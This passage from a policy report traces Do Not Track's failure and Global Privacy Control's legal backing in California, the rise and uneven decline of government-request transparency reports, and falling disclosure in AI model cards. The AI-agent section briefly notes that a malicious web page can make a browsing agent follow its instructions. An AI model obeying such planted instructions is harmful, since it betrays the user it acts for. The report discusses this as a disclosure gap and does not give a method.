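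The group split the work into two documents. Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, define the signal, and define tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and using, keeping or sharing it outside the context it came from. They leave the site's duties to other documents. The group's own attempt at those duties is Doty, West and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking Compliance and Scope*. Under it, the site a person meant to visit could go on collecting data and tailoring its pages, but could not pass the data to third parties that the rules barred from collecting it. A third party had to stop linking the person's visits to different sites unless the person consented or it permanently removed anything identifying. It could still collect what it needed for four purposes:

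- limiting how often someone saw the same advertisement
- billing and auditing
- security
- fixing faults

A site could also refuse, provided it told the browser and gave its reasons in its privacy policy.

### The fight over Do Not Track

The group's members disagreed over whether the signal should stop companies from collecting browsing data or only from using it to target advertisements. Jonathan Mayer of Stanford, Tom Lowenthal of Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted limits on collection. Shane Wiley of Yahoo and the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, wanted companies to keep more of the data for purposes such as market research. The final list of permitted purposes does not include market research, so the advertisers lost that point, at least in the written text.

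Advertisers won the dispute over Do Not Track's default setting. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Microsoft said it was putting privacy first, and advertisers replied that a signal set by a software company did not show what a user wanted. Roy Fielding of Adobe, who was editing the standard, added a rule to the Apache web server's default configuration that discarded the signal when it came from that browser. Apache's developers later removed the rule. In October the Digital Advertising Alliance said that companies did not have to honour signals switched on by browser makers. The text Fielding edited with David Singer requires a general-purpose browser to leave the setting off until the user makes a choice.

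In July 2013 the group's chairs, Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter of Intel, refused to use the advertising industry's draft as the basis for the compliance rules. Mayer quit the same month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The alliance withdrew in September. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that W3C promised to continue "with renewed momentum", though Swire, who had also just left, doubted it would succeed.

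Yahoo stopped honouring Do Not Track in 2014. Microsoft stopped turning the signal on by default in 2015, but the companies that had complained about the default did not come back, so it was probably not the main obstacle. In 2016 Mike O'Neill, whose company Baycloud made consent software, asked W3C to keep the working group open. He listed Twitter and the publishing site Medium among those that followed parts of the standard, but Twitter stopped in 2017.

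Browser makers also implemented only part of Do Not Track. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, but only Microsoft's had a built-in way for sites to request and record exceptions, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). In *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, Baycloud blames both the browser makers and the advertising industry, which it accuses of refusing to respect the signal.

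W3C closed the Do Not Track group on 17 January 2019. Members had discussed how to word the reason. In one draft it was a lack of W3C members willing to implement the standard, and a correction suggested in a message from W3C's Seltzer changed this to a lack of willing sites. The published reasons were too little use of the standard and no sign of planned support from browsers, third parties or "the ecosystem at large". A month later Apple removed the setting from Safari (University of Oxford, 2020). By then the signal could harm its users, because an unusual browser setting helps trackers tell visitors apart.

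### How California made a similar signal binding

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. That right now also covers "sharing", which means passing data to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across sites. Rules in force since August 2020 require businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid opt-out request. Two months later, a group of privacy advocates, browser makers and publishers launched one such signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC).

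Global Privacy Control is technically simpler than Do Not Track. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with every request, and scripts on the page can read the same setting. The signal has no value for agreeing to tracking and does not allow extensions. A site can publish a file stating that it supports the signal, though such a file could become as meaningless as a P3P policy.

The standard, still a working draft, requires very little of websites. *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lets sites interpret the signal as they find most appropriate where no law applies. The duty to obey the signal comes from binding state law. Do Not Track had put that duty in a voluntary document, where it failed. Justin Brookman, an editor of the GPC draft, once co-chaired the Do Not Track group.

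California's first public penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that Sephora let other companies track its online customers in return for analytics and advertising services, which counted as a sale. Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data, and its website ignored GPC. At the time, the law gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after a warning, and Bonta said Sephora had failed to do so.

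Enforcement has since spread. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly checking companies' compliance with Global Privacy Control (Rubash, 2025, *Multi-State Privacy Investigation Targets GPC Compliance*). In November 2026, California's privacy agency fined the car rental company Hertz $1.55 million, partly for not processing opt-out signals. Hertz must also test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices (CalPrivacy, 2026, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*). The clothing retailer Filson had to stop selling and sharing data with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied.

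Companies can still comply in appearance only. Investigators tested the "Decline All" button that the vehicle maker Polaris offered visitors and saw it set off a Meta tracker, according to De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*. Internet Explorer never ran this kind of test on P3P policies. Polaris agreed to pay $910,986.

### The law for browser makers

Until recently the duty applied only to websites. As the law firm BCLP points out, nothing required browser makers to offer the signal. Brave and Firefox offered it, but people using Chrome or Edge had to install an extension.

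In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to change this, but in October 2025 he signed its successor, AB 566 (the Opt Me Out Act). The privacy agency sponsored AB 566, and EPIC supported it (*California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online*, 2025). Consumer Reports, one of GPC's founders, urged Newsom to sign it. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026), written for the agency, explains that from 1 January 2027 every browser, on computers and phones, must include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. A browser maker that provides the setting is not liable if a website ignores the signal.

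With less than a month to go, the large browsers are at different stages:

- Microsoft has added the setting to Edge, at first only in the United States. Google was still testing it in an experimental version of Chrome in late October, according to Marteklas (2026), in *Lepiej późno niż wcale?*.
- Apple put it in a test version of Safari in November. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found it working but complained that Apple had buried it in the Advanced tab.

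On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed tighter rules for websites. They would expressly name GPC as a valid signal and require businesses to honour it before loading any tracker used to sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

### Does the law explain the difference?

Windows Report's *Google Chrome catches up on Global Privacy Control* gives the usual explanation, that websites could ignore Do Not Track because no law backed it. Browser makers' behaviour also suggests that legal backing matters. In January 2023, more than two years after GPC's launch, a member of the Chromium project, which develops the code underlying Chrome, wrote in *Proposal of web facing feature about Sec-GPC implementation* that Chrome was "still undecided". Czarnecki's *Intent to Prototype* (2026), the proposal that finally led to working code, gave the new California law as a reason.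 Czarnecki seems to have been an outside contributor, so this is not Google's account of its motives. But Google's plans also suggest that the law influenced it, since the switch will probably appear only where the law requires it, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*.

A narrower definition may have helped GPC. It targets the sale and sharing of data and leaves more room for collecting it, so it takes less away from advertisers. Its designers also did not have to agree on what tracking meant, because legislatures had already defined selling and sharing. But *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that companies are still unsure how far an opt-out reaches. The definition also cannot explain why the largest browsers did not adopt GPC until 2026, because GPC had covered the sale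 of data from the start.

The advertising market had also changed. By 2020 Safari and Firefox blocked many tracking cookies whatever websites did, so advertisers had already lost some of the data that Do Not Track would have denied them. This may have softened their resistance to Global Privacy Control, and the effect is hard to separate from that of the law. But advertisers still have reason to resist the signal. Czarnecki warned that turning it on by default in Chromium would have a significant effect on advertising, and companies were still being caught ignoring it in late 2026. A good test of the law's effect would be to visit the same sites from California and from a state with no such law, and compare how they treat the signal.

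Enforcement is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because it is how a law affects companies that would rather not comply. Without it, thousands of sites published false P3P policies in 2010, even though doing so could already have been illegal. Even with enforcement, compliance with GPC is patchy. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Some of those cases may have been lawful, since a business can still pass data to a contractor that uses it only on the business's behalf, and an outside test may not reveal whether that is happening. The law has therefore done more so far to put the setting into browsers than to make websites respect it. Only a few companies make large browsers, and anyone can check whether a browser has the setting. Finding out what a website does with the signal takes an investigation,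 and California has carried out few of those compared with the number of sites that sell data.

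## Company reports on government data requests, 2010 to 2026

Police and intelligence agencies often ask technology and phone companies for customer information, such as the name behind an account or the contents of emails. Since 2010, many companies have published regular transparency reports on how many of these requests they receive and how often they hand over data. Many also count government demands to remove content. Few laws require these figures, so the practice spread without the legal backing that Global Privacy Control needed. A company can also stop reporting, or leave something out, without anyone revising a standard.

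Since about 2019, advocates and journalists have described company reporting on government data requests as fading. They may mean that fewer companies publish reports, that fewer start publishing them, or that the reports contain less. There is good evidence that far fewer companies started after 2015, and several well-known companies have cut back. There is little sign that the total number of reporting companies fell.

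### Google's first report and the Snowden disclosures

Google launched its Government Requests tool in April 2010 (Google, 2010). It showed how many requests each country had made from July to December 2009 for user data and for content removal. The United States made 3,580 requests for data and 123 for removal, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010). Google had complied with about 80% of the removal requests. It did not yet disclose how often it handed over user data, but it promised updates every six months and hoped other companies would follow.

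Google linked the tool to its commitments under the Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies and civil society groups agree on principles for privacy and free expression. *Case Study #3*, from the Washington think tank New America, says Google was also reacting to events in China and wanted to reform the US law on when police could demand data.

Few companies followed at first. Twitter, which had hired people from Google, published its first report in 2012, and Microsoft did so in March 2013. That summer, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on NSA surveillance, and customers lost confidence in how US companies handled their data. Within a year, almost all the major online services were publishing reports, and phone and cable companies had started to as well. Each new report put pressure on competitors, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation's scorecard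 *Who Has Your Back?*, which since 2011 had rated companies partly on whether they published such reports.

Access Now, a digital rights group, has kept a list of companies that publish these reports since 2014. Its *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025), last updated in November 2024, lists 85 companies and gives a date for each one's first report.

| Period | Companies publishing a first report | Running total |
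|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 2 | 2 |
| 2013 | 7 | 9 |
| 2014 | 24 | 33 |
| 2015 | 23 | 56 |
| 2016–2018 | 10 | 66 |
| 2019–2021 | 18 | 84 |
| 2022–November 2024 | 1 | 85 |

*Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) uses an earlier edition of the index to describe growth from two reporting companies in 2012 to 71 in 2020. The 71 is better read as the number of companies that had ever reported, because Access Now keeps a company on the list after it stops. Its 2019 list of 70 included Medium and DreamHost, which had each published a single report.

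### What US law lets companies publish

For years US companies could not publish figures on the national security requests they received. In 2013 Twitter announced that it had joined other companies and civil liberties groups in pressing the government to allow such reporting. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 allowed companies to publish the figures but did not require it. The US Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) sets out four formats, all of which use ranges instead of exact numbers.

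| How often | How the company groups its figures | Width of each range |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | National security letters, orders for content, and orders for other data, with the last split by legal authority | 1,000 |
| Twice a year | The same, without the split by legal authority | 500 |
| Twice a year | All national security requests together | 250 |
| Once a year | All national security requests together | 100 |

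National security letters are demands for customer records that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. Separate orders come under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In every reporting format, a company can also give a range for the number of accounts or other identifiers that the government targeted.

A company that reports in narrower ranges must give less detail about the type of request, and to use the narrowest range it must also wait at least a year after the reporting period. In the first two formats, figures on surveillance orders must be at least 180 days old. A company must wait 540 days before including the first order it receives concerning a new product.

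Every scale starts at zero. Under the first format, a company that received no letters and one that received 900 would both publish "0–999".

New America's case study dates the surge in reporting to within a year of the Snowden disclosures, but its *A Spotlight on Transparency*, written after a 2019 panel, places the surge after the 2015 act. The dates in Access Now's index support the case study. At least 40 of the 85 companies first reported between the disclosures and the act, and no more than ten did so in the rest of 2015. The act may have made later reports fuller, but it cannot have started the surge.

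### Fewer new reporters and a muddled statistic

Access Now's *Going dark*, a post published in October 2019, reported that growth in the number of companies publishing transparency reports had slowed and that some companies were updating their reports irregularly. This evidence was narrower than the claim in the post's title that companies were releasing "fewer transparency reports, less data".

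According to the index's dates, 47 companies published a first report in 2014 and 2015, and only 13 did in the following four years. Part of the reason for this slowdown may be that most of the obvious candidates had already started. Nextgov's September 2019 article *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* found that almost every large technology firm with a big consumer business had started reporting within two years of Snowden's disclosures. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because some large companies never started. In January 2025, Access Now was still asking Spotify, PayPal and Venmo for their first reports.

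Access Now's 2019 post gives contradictory figures on irregular updating. It states that only 12 of the 70 companies had a report for every year since their first, which would mean that 83% had missed at least one year. Further down, it puts the share that failed to report continuously at 15.71%, or 11 companies.

The later index fits the lower failure rate much better. It shows 66 companies that started reporting by the end of 2018, and about a dozen of them have a gap before 2019. Access Now may have written that "only 12" companies reported every year when about 12 had failed to. This is uncertain because the index records the years that the data cover, and a company may have filled a gap later. Still, the 12-in-70 figure is not reliable evidence that most companies reported irregularly.

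Most companies on the list were also still reporting in 2024. The index has data for 2023 or later from 72 of the 85, but it omits a report from X, formerly Twitter, on the first half of 2024, so the true number is at least 73. This share somewhat overstates how many companies kept reporting, because the list leaves out Time Warner Cable, which stopped when another company bought it.

Some of the apparent growth from 70 to 85 may also come from a change in what Access Now lists. It used to list only companies with figures on government requests, but it now also accepts those that publish only how they enforce their own content rules.

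### Companies that stopped reporting

Mergers ended some of the reports that covered the most people. Time Warner Cable had published figures for about two years when Charter Communications bought it in 2016. Charter discontinued the reports, which had covered some 15 million customers, and removed the old ones from its website. The same year, Frontier Communications bought about 2.2 million broadband accounts from Verizon, which published reports. Frontier had still published none by September 2019. The buyers were not bound by the sellers' reporting practices, so these customers could lose the reports without anyone deciding that reporting was a bad idea.

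Other organizations stopped reporting or delayed starting. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, last reported for 2015. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, told Nextgov that the staff wanted to continue but lacked the time. Stripe, a payments company, endorsed transparency reports on its blog in 2012. In 2018 it promised to publish its own "in the near future", but more than a year later it had not.

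eBay appeared to have stopped in 2013, and its last report survived only in the Internet Archive's copy. It resumed in May 2021. eBay's *2020 Global Transparency Report* (2021) counts 38,497 law enforcement requests for user records, and eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) counts 19,611. Both give only worldwide totals for requests and for the records eBay handed over. A reader cannot tell which countries asked or how many requests eBay refused. eBay also warns in both that it is reporting voluntarily and that future reports may differ in substance.

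The index dates eBay's first report to 2021, but eBay was resuming its reporting after a lapse. Such lapses are easy to miss in a count of companies.

### Companies that published less

Amazon kept publishing reports but dropped the category for court orders to remove user content. In June 2018 it reported that it had received none. Its next two reports, in January and July 2019, omitted the category, so readers could not tell whether Amazon had started to receive such orders. Amazon had also never given separate figures for requests for recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant.

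The change at X was much larger. Twitter's twentieth report, which covered the second half of 2021, listed a record 47,572 legal demands to remove content, according to ITPro's *Twitter reports largest ever period for data requests in new transparency report*. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Its first report under him came out in September 2024 and covered only January to June of that year, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*.

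When X published that report, it removed all the earlier ones from its site, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025). Access Now called this "a clear attempt to reduce transparency and accountability", though the motive is its inference. Readers need figures from both before and after the sale to tell whether Twitter resisted governments more often before it, and X now offers only the later set.

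The new report also gave little detail. X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* counts 18,737 government requests for account information and states that X disclosed data in 52.82% of cases. It gives separate figures for the United States, Japan, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but groups the other 4,175 requests under "All Others", so readers in Brazil or India could not learn how many their own government had made. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* was a little better because it referred readers to separate pages for certain countries. Requests rose to 20,925, and the disclosure rate fell slightly, to 50.57%.

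Amazon's missing line and X's missing archive would count as removals in a standard. Amazon's was close to a silent change, because readers had to compare two reports to find it. But a transparency report, unlike a standard, has no fixed list of contents, so outsiders who object when a company drops something cannot point to a rule it broke.

### Thirteen telecom companies compared

Counting reports is a poor way to judge their quality. Ballard and Parsons, of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, assessed the reports of 13 telecom companies in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2013 to mid-2020. They chose the largest companies that had published reports and scored each on five criteria. Companies that satisfied at least 75% of the items under a criterion fully met it, and those that satisfied 50% to 74% partly met it.

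| Criterion | What the researchers looked for | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Types and numbers of requests, how many led to disclosure, how many customers they affected | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Availability | Regular reports and a page that keeps the old ones | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmability | A promise to notify customers, and ways for them to find out more or control their data | 2 | 6 | 5 |
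| Internal signalling | The company's privacy policy, its procedure for requests and the reasons behind it | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| External signalling | The relevant laws, the process for police, the role of outside suppliers and every country where the company operates | 9 | 3 | 1 |

No company fully met all five. TekSavvy, a Canadian internet provider, and Telefonica, assessed for its British business O2, came closest with four each. Shaw, another Canadian provider, did worst, fully meeting none and partly meeting only external signalling.

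Companies in the three countries left out different things. American companies generally published good figures but made weak promises to tell customers about requests. British law barred companies from publishing figures on domestic interception warrants, so they described laws and procedures instead. Vodafone's 2016 legal annex was 147 pages long. Canadian companies varied the most. TekSavvy changed its policies in response to outside questions, while Bell Canada published no report.

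The Canadian companies Shaw and Videotron gave some figures in ranges of 0 to 100. They cited voluntary government guidelines, but did not fully adopt the other parts of those guidelines. Ballard and Parsons thought the ranges gave only "the illusion of transparency", because a reader could not tell whether a company had received any requests. National security figures from US companies have the same problem, but US law sets those ranges.

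The study found that some companies became more open over time while others did not. Rogers and Sasktel added detail to their reports, AT&T began to cover its subsidiaries in Central and South America, and Verizon promised to notify customers after the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised it. Telus kept the same low level of detail from its first report onwards, BT left a gap of four years between reports, and Vodafone had not published its main statement on law enforcement since 2015.

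Access Now's index still lists Vodafone data for every year from 2013 to 2024. Ballard and Parsons were looking for a particular regular report, whereas the index includes any public statistics on the subject. So anyone who claims that a company "stopped reporting" has to specify what it stopped publishing.

The comparison cannot show whether reports got better or worse over time, because each company got one set of scores for its whole run of reports. It also left out companies that never reported, and Ballard and Parsons did not test whether better reports made anyone more accountable. Parsons's earlier paper, *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, found that telecom reports had changed some companies' behaviour but had done little to make governments more accountable. Canadian companies also routinely left out help with government surveillance that the law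 did not require them to give.

### New reporters since 2019

The number of companies publishing their first report rose again soon after the warnings of 2019. Eighteen companies on the index started between 2019 and 2021, more than in the previous three years. TikTok, which Nextgov had criticised for publishing nothing, released its first report in December 2019. Zoom agreed to publish one in April 2020 after a letter from Access Now and pressure from policymakers.

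Some of them were outside the regions where the practice began. ShareChat in India started reporting in 2019, the South African phone company MTN in 2020, and Mercado Libre in Argentina and Xiaomi in China in 2021. Access Now also names Kakao of South Korea as an example, although Kakao has reported since 2015. Companies based in Africa, Asia and Latin America still make up only eight of the 85, and one of them, Liquid in Kenya, has data only for 2017.

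AI developers have also begun to report government data requests. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025. OpenAI received 224 requests for information such as account details and disclosed data in 146 cases. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62, and it disclosed data in one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic published figures for the same months. The index omits both companies, so its count of one new reporter since 2021 is too low.

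These newcomers weaken the claim that reporting is dying out, but not the complaint that companies with a longer history of reporting have become less open. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025), which scores large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies, found them stagnating and in some cases "retreating from transparency entirely". Because the index covers so many aspects, the overall result may have little to do with government requests.

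### Mandatory reports and less outside attention

In 2026 GNI brought together companies, civil society groups and outside experts to discuss the state of reporting. In GNI's account of the meeting, *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions and demands*, Ross (2026) calls transparency reporting "standard tech industry practice", though companies differ widely in how much detail they give. Telecom companies do worse than online platforms. Ranking Digital Rights recently assessed 12 of them and found that they had become less transparent over time. One possible reason is that many are state-owned or depend on government licences that restrict what they can publish.

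Participants felt that outsiders were paying less attention to the reports than before, and some companies heard little from civil society groups after publishing. The groups replied that they still relied on the figures. Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani organisation, uses them in court cases over online censorship, and Paradigm Initiative uses them in its yearly assessment of digital rights across Africa. But such groups are short of money, have more reports to read, and seldom tell the companies when they use one. An employee who has to justify the cost of a report may therefore have no evidence that anyone reads it.

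Ross's account is useful because companies rarely discuss these internal arguments in public. But it is weak evidence of how common the arguments are, because the participants were GNI members and invited experts, the discussion was mostly anonymous, and Ross doesn't say how many companies had lost interest.

The participants also discussed laws that require other kinds of transparency report. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish figures on how they moderate content, and Britain, India and Japan have their own reporting rules. In some companies, these duties seem to have reduced support for voluntary reports, including those on government requests. Smaller companies in particular may lack the staff to produce both kinds. In other companies, the required reports have strengthened the habit of publishing. eBay publishes a DSA report and still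 produces its voluntary one.

Meta is a public example of mandatory reports affecting voluntary ones. In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that all the company's reports would become twice-yearly from 2026, to fit the timing of reports required under the DSA and other rules. In March 2026, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postponed the figures on government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 until later in 2026 because of that change. Meta did publish its figures on content it had restricted under local law.

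Reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act can replace only part of what companies publish voluntarily. The act covers some government requests for data. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, publishes figures under it on requests from EU member states, but these don't include requests from the United States, India or Turkey. If a company drops its voluntary report and keeps the European one, its users can no longer see figures on requests from those countries.

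## What AI developers disclose about their models, 2023 to 2026

Customers, researchers and regulators want AI developers to disclose not only government data requests but also what went into a model, what dangerous things it can do and how it was tested. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of this to publish, usually in a document released with the model. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of these disclosures, was about 41 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. Around two-thirds of that fall came from scoring a different set of companies. The rest reflects some real loss of information, most clearly at a few companies.

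### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that each released model come with a model card, a short document on its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, mentions the datasheet, which does the same for training data. There are many other formats, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve.

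A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and rules around the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, for example, describes how the company's staff and software detected misuse. Its card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for a user, covers whether users could get the agent to break its rules, whether it made up facts, and how much it could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

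Companies use the two names loosely. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as giving "essential information", including a model's known limitations and safety performance. The contents vary because each company chooses what to include, and many leave out basic facts such as the model's size.

### How the index works

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Gemini, that companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. A company gets one point for each of 100 items, called indicators, that it adequately discloses about its main model.

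| Group | Indicators | Examples | Average points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Size of the training data, computing power, energy use | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Results of capability and risk tests, names of outside testers | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | Amount of use, rules for users, incident reporting | 17.8 |

Two researchers score every indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Each company then sees its scores and can correct them or disclose more. This step raised the average 2025 score by almost 10 points, so a company's result depends partly on how much work it puts into answering.

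The method has changed twice since the first edition.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or other developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The developers | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

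For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same indicators, but the researchers asked developers to write reports about themselves. In these reports, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in the average score, from 37 to 58, to the use of developer reports.

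### How much of the fall is real

The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and none of them scored above 32. It no longer included the developer that had scored 85 in 2024. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
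| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |

AI21 Labs' score fell by less than 10 points, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

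Part of the remaining fall comes from a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers wrote them using what they could find. In 2025, companies whose reports the researchers wrote scored about half as much as the others. Part of that gap arose because those companies published less. On six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something, such as a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for companies that wrote their own reports. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average fell by less than 2 points, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the declines at the other five.

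The new indicators make even these comparisons uncertain. Many are stricter: a company used to get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others are easier to meet. A company now has to name only its five largest data sources, for instance, and can get a point for energy use by explaining that its cloud provider has the figure. A company that published exactly what it had before could therefore have gained or lost points, and Wan and colleagues do not estimate the overall effect.

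Their best evidence of a real decline is information that companies once gave and then withheld:

- AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions that training took.
- OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had earlier given as Microsoft. It also wrote much less about how it enforces its rules for users.
- Meta had published a list of behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published none for Llama 4.

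Stricter scoring cannot explain these losses. Some of the other examples are weaker. Wan and colleagues count it as a loss that Meta no longer says how many chips it used, but Meta did give the total chip time, 7.38 million hours, which is more useful for estimating how much computing a model took. Mistral lost a point for open weights (files that let anyone run the model) because its main model in 2025 was closed, which is a change in what the company sells as well as in what it discloses.

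Wan and colleagues give examples but no score for the nine unchanged indicators alone. Such a score would have been the cleanest test of whether companies disclosed less. There is good evidence that Meta and OpenAI did, and Mistral probably did too. Scores for Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only 2 to 6 points, which the new indicators could explain.

### Fewer companies took part

In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 (74%) agreed to submit reports. In 2025 they contacted 23, and only seven (30%) agreed. The percentage fell partly because they contacted more companies, but the number of reports also halved, and all seven companies had submitted one before.

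Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to write a report. One company that declined told the researchers that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. Anthropic declined to write a report but discussed its scores with the researchers at length.

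IBM and Writer show that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM met six indicators that no other company did. It let outsiders examine its training data and estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million to build. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies sell to businesses, which may want to know about a model's data and risks before they build on it. The researchers found that the companies thought to use the most computing power were the least open about it, so these two exceptions are weak evidence about the most powerful models.

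The December 2025 edition is still the latest. A journal published the paper about it in 2026, so some references give that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a separate yearly review, repeats the finding that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, so readers could easily count the same finding twice.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at a White House meeting in 2023 and an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune.

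Google called the charge of broken promises "inaccurate". It had released the model as a preview and, according to the card, would publish a full technical report only once per model family, after general release. A longer report appeared in late June. In a later version of the card, Google renamed the March model from "Preview" to "Experimental" to distinguish it from a newer preview.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to name the government agencies that had tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers.

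The lawmakers' definition is more useful for safety because someone can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Under Google's reading, a company can release a model to millions of people months before it has to give them a full report.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in 2025. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Prioritizing more capable models is reasonable, since a weaker model is less likely to have new dangerous abilities. But this approach lets the company decide which models need a report, and outsiders have no test results they could use to check its decision.

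Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4. Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's and reports that safety researchers criticised it too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, states that Meta released no technical report for the model.

### What developers publish about AI agents

A model card may reveal little about an agent, a product that uses the model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025.

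Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and no information was available about outside testing of 23 agents. Benchmark results for abilities were slightly more common, with developers reporting them for nine agents. Half of the agents' developers referred to a general safety framework, so published policies were much more common than published test results.

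Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. The researchers counted only information about the agent itself. A small company whose agent runs on Claude therefore got no credit for Anthropic's tests of Claude, which may be the most thorough testing of the agent's main component. This is still fair, because an agent's tools and permissions create risks that tests of a chatbot miss. For example, a malicious web page can make an agent that browses the internet follow the page's instructions.

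These figures cannot show whether disclosure about agents got better or worse, because the 2024 edition covered a different set of agents and collected different information. Staufer and colleagues may have missed some published material, since they gave companies four weeks to correct their entries and only four companies sent substantive comments.

### More about misuse, less about how companies build models

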